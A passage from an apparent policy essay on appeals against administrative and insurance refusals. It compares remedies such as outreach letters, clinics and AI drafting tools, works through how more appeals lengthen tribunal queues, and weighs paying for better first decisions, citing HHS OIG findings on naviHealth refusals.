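Whether help with appeals widens or narrows the gap therefore depends on who uses it, and the effect may change over time. An early widening matters less if one person's successful appeal makes nobody else worse off. In property tax it does harm, because each owner's reduction raises the bills of those who did not appeal.

The organisation offering help can influence who gets it first. It could start in districts with low appeal rates, if a random sample shows that errors are common there. It could also file appeals for a whole group, as condominium associations do in Cook County, so that residents benefit without needing to know about the service.

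| Remedy | Stage repaired | Cost | Strength of evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic forwarding | Filing a second appeal | An outside review of every upheld denial | Good on results, weak on whether insurers take more care | People who never file the first appeal |
| Recheck from the institution's records | Every stage, for a known error | Staff time, much of it spent on correct cases | Strong, from one large UK exercise | Unknown errors and facts missing from the records |
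| Letters inviting people to apply | Learning of a possible error | Low per letter, plus the cost of applications | Good evidence of a poor response in the UK | People who distrust or misunderstand the letter |
| Information, guides and guarantees | Deciding to file and filing | Low, though a guarantee pays out when appeals fail | A randomised trial in one city | Unequal treatment by reviewers |
| Clinics and navigators | Filing and presenting the case | High per person | Mixed, mostly from studies of lawyers | People who don't look for help |
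| Agents paid from savings | Filing and presenting the case | A share of the appellant's saving | Limited, from comparisons without random assignment | Small claims and people whom agents don't approach |
| AI drafting tools | Understanding the notice, filing and presenting the case | Low per letter, with more work for reviewers | Weak, mainly inferred from the effects of filing costs | Missing evidence and unequal take-up |

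### Longer queues or better first decisions

If these remedies work, more cases will reach reviewers. Suppose a tribunal can decide 1,000 cases a month and receives 1,000. An outreach campaign then raises the number it receives to 1,300. After a year, 3,600 cases are waiting, and a new appellant waits more than three and a half months longer than before the campaign. People who can't manage without the money may give up, including some with strong cases who would have appealed anyway. The tribunal could decide cases faster, but hurried reviewers may make more mistakes, as in the example of the one-tap appeal button.

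This objection is serious when applied to encouraging appeals without paying for more reviewers, but weaker when applied to correcting errors, because the agency can spend money on its first decisions instead. Suppose it issues 10,000 refusals, 1,000 of them wrong, and a second check before each refusal would cost £10 and prevent half of the errors. The checks would cost £100,000. If each appeal costs £400 to handle and 10 per cent of wrongly refused people appeal, the checks would avoid 50 appeals and save £20,000. If 60 per cent appeal, the checks would avoid 300 and save £120,000, which is more than they cost.

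Careless refusals cost the agency little when few people appeal, and a rise in appeals can make it worthwhile to decide more carefully. Shavell argues that correcting errors through appeals can cost less than taking greater care in every case. His argument is strongest when few people need to appeal.

Regulators can also use existing appeals to find where first decisions need attention. HHS OIG found that one contractor, naviHealth, handled half of the requests for nursing facilities and refused 14 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent when insurers decided themselves. Insurers reversed 97 per cent of the naviHealth refusals that people appealed. HHS OIG recommended that Medicare's administrators fix any breakdown in the first reviews, which would also help patients who don't appeal. The administrators neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation.

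An agency has less reason to move money to its first decisions if another part of government pays for the tribunal. Charging the agency for each appeal it loses would give it more reason, but it might avoid the charge by conceding more cases before a ruling. Charging for concessions too would prevent that, but would give the agency a reason to defend refusals it should give up. Funding the additional checks directly avoids both problems, provided someone outside the agency measures whether its error rate falls.
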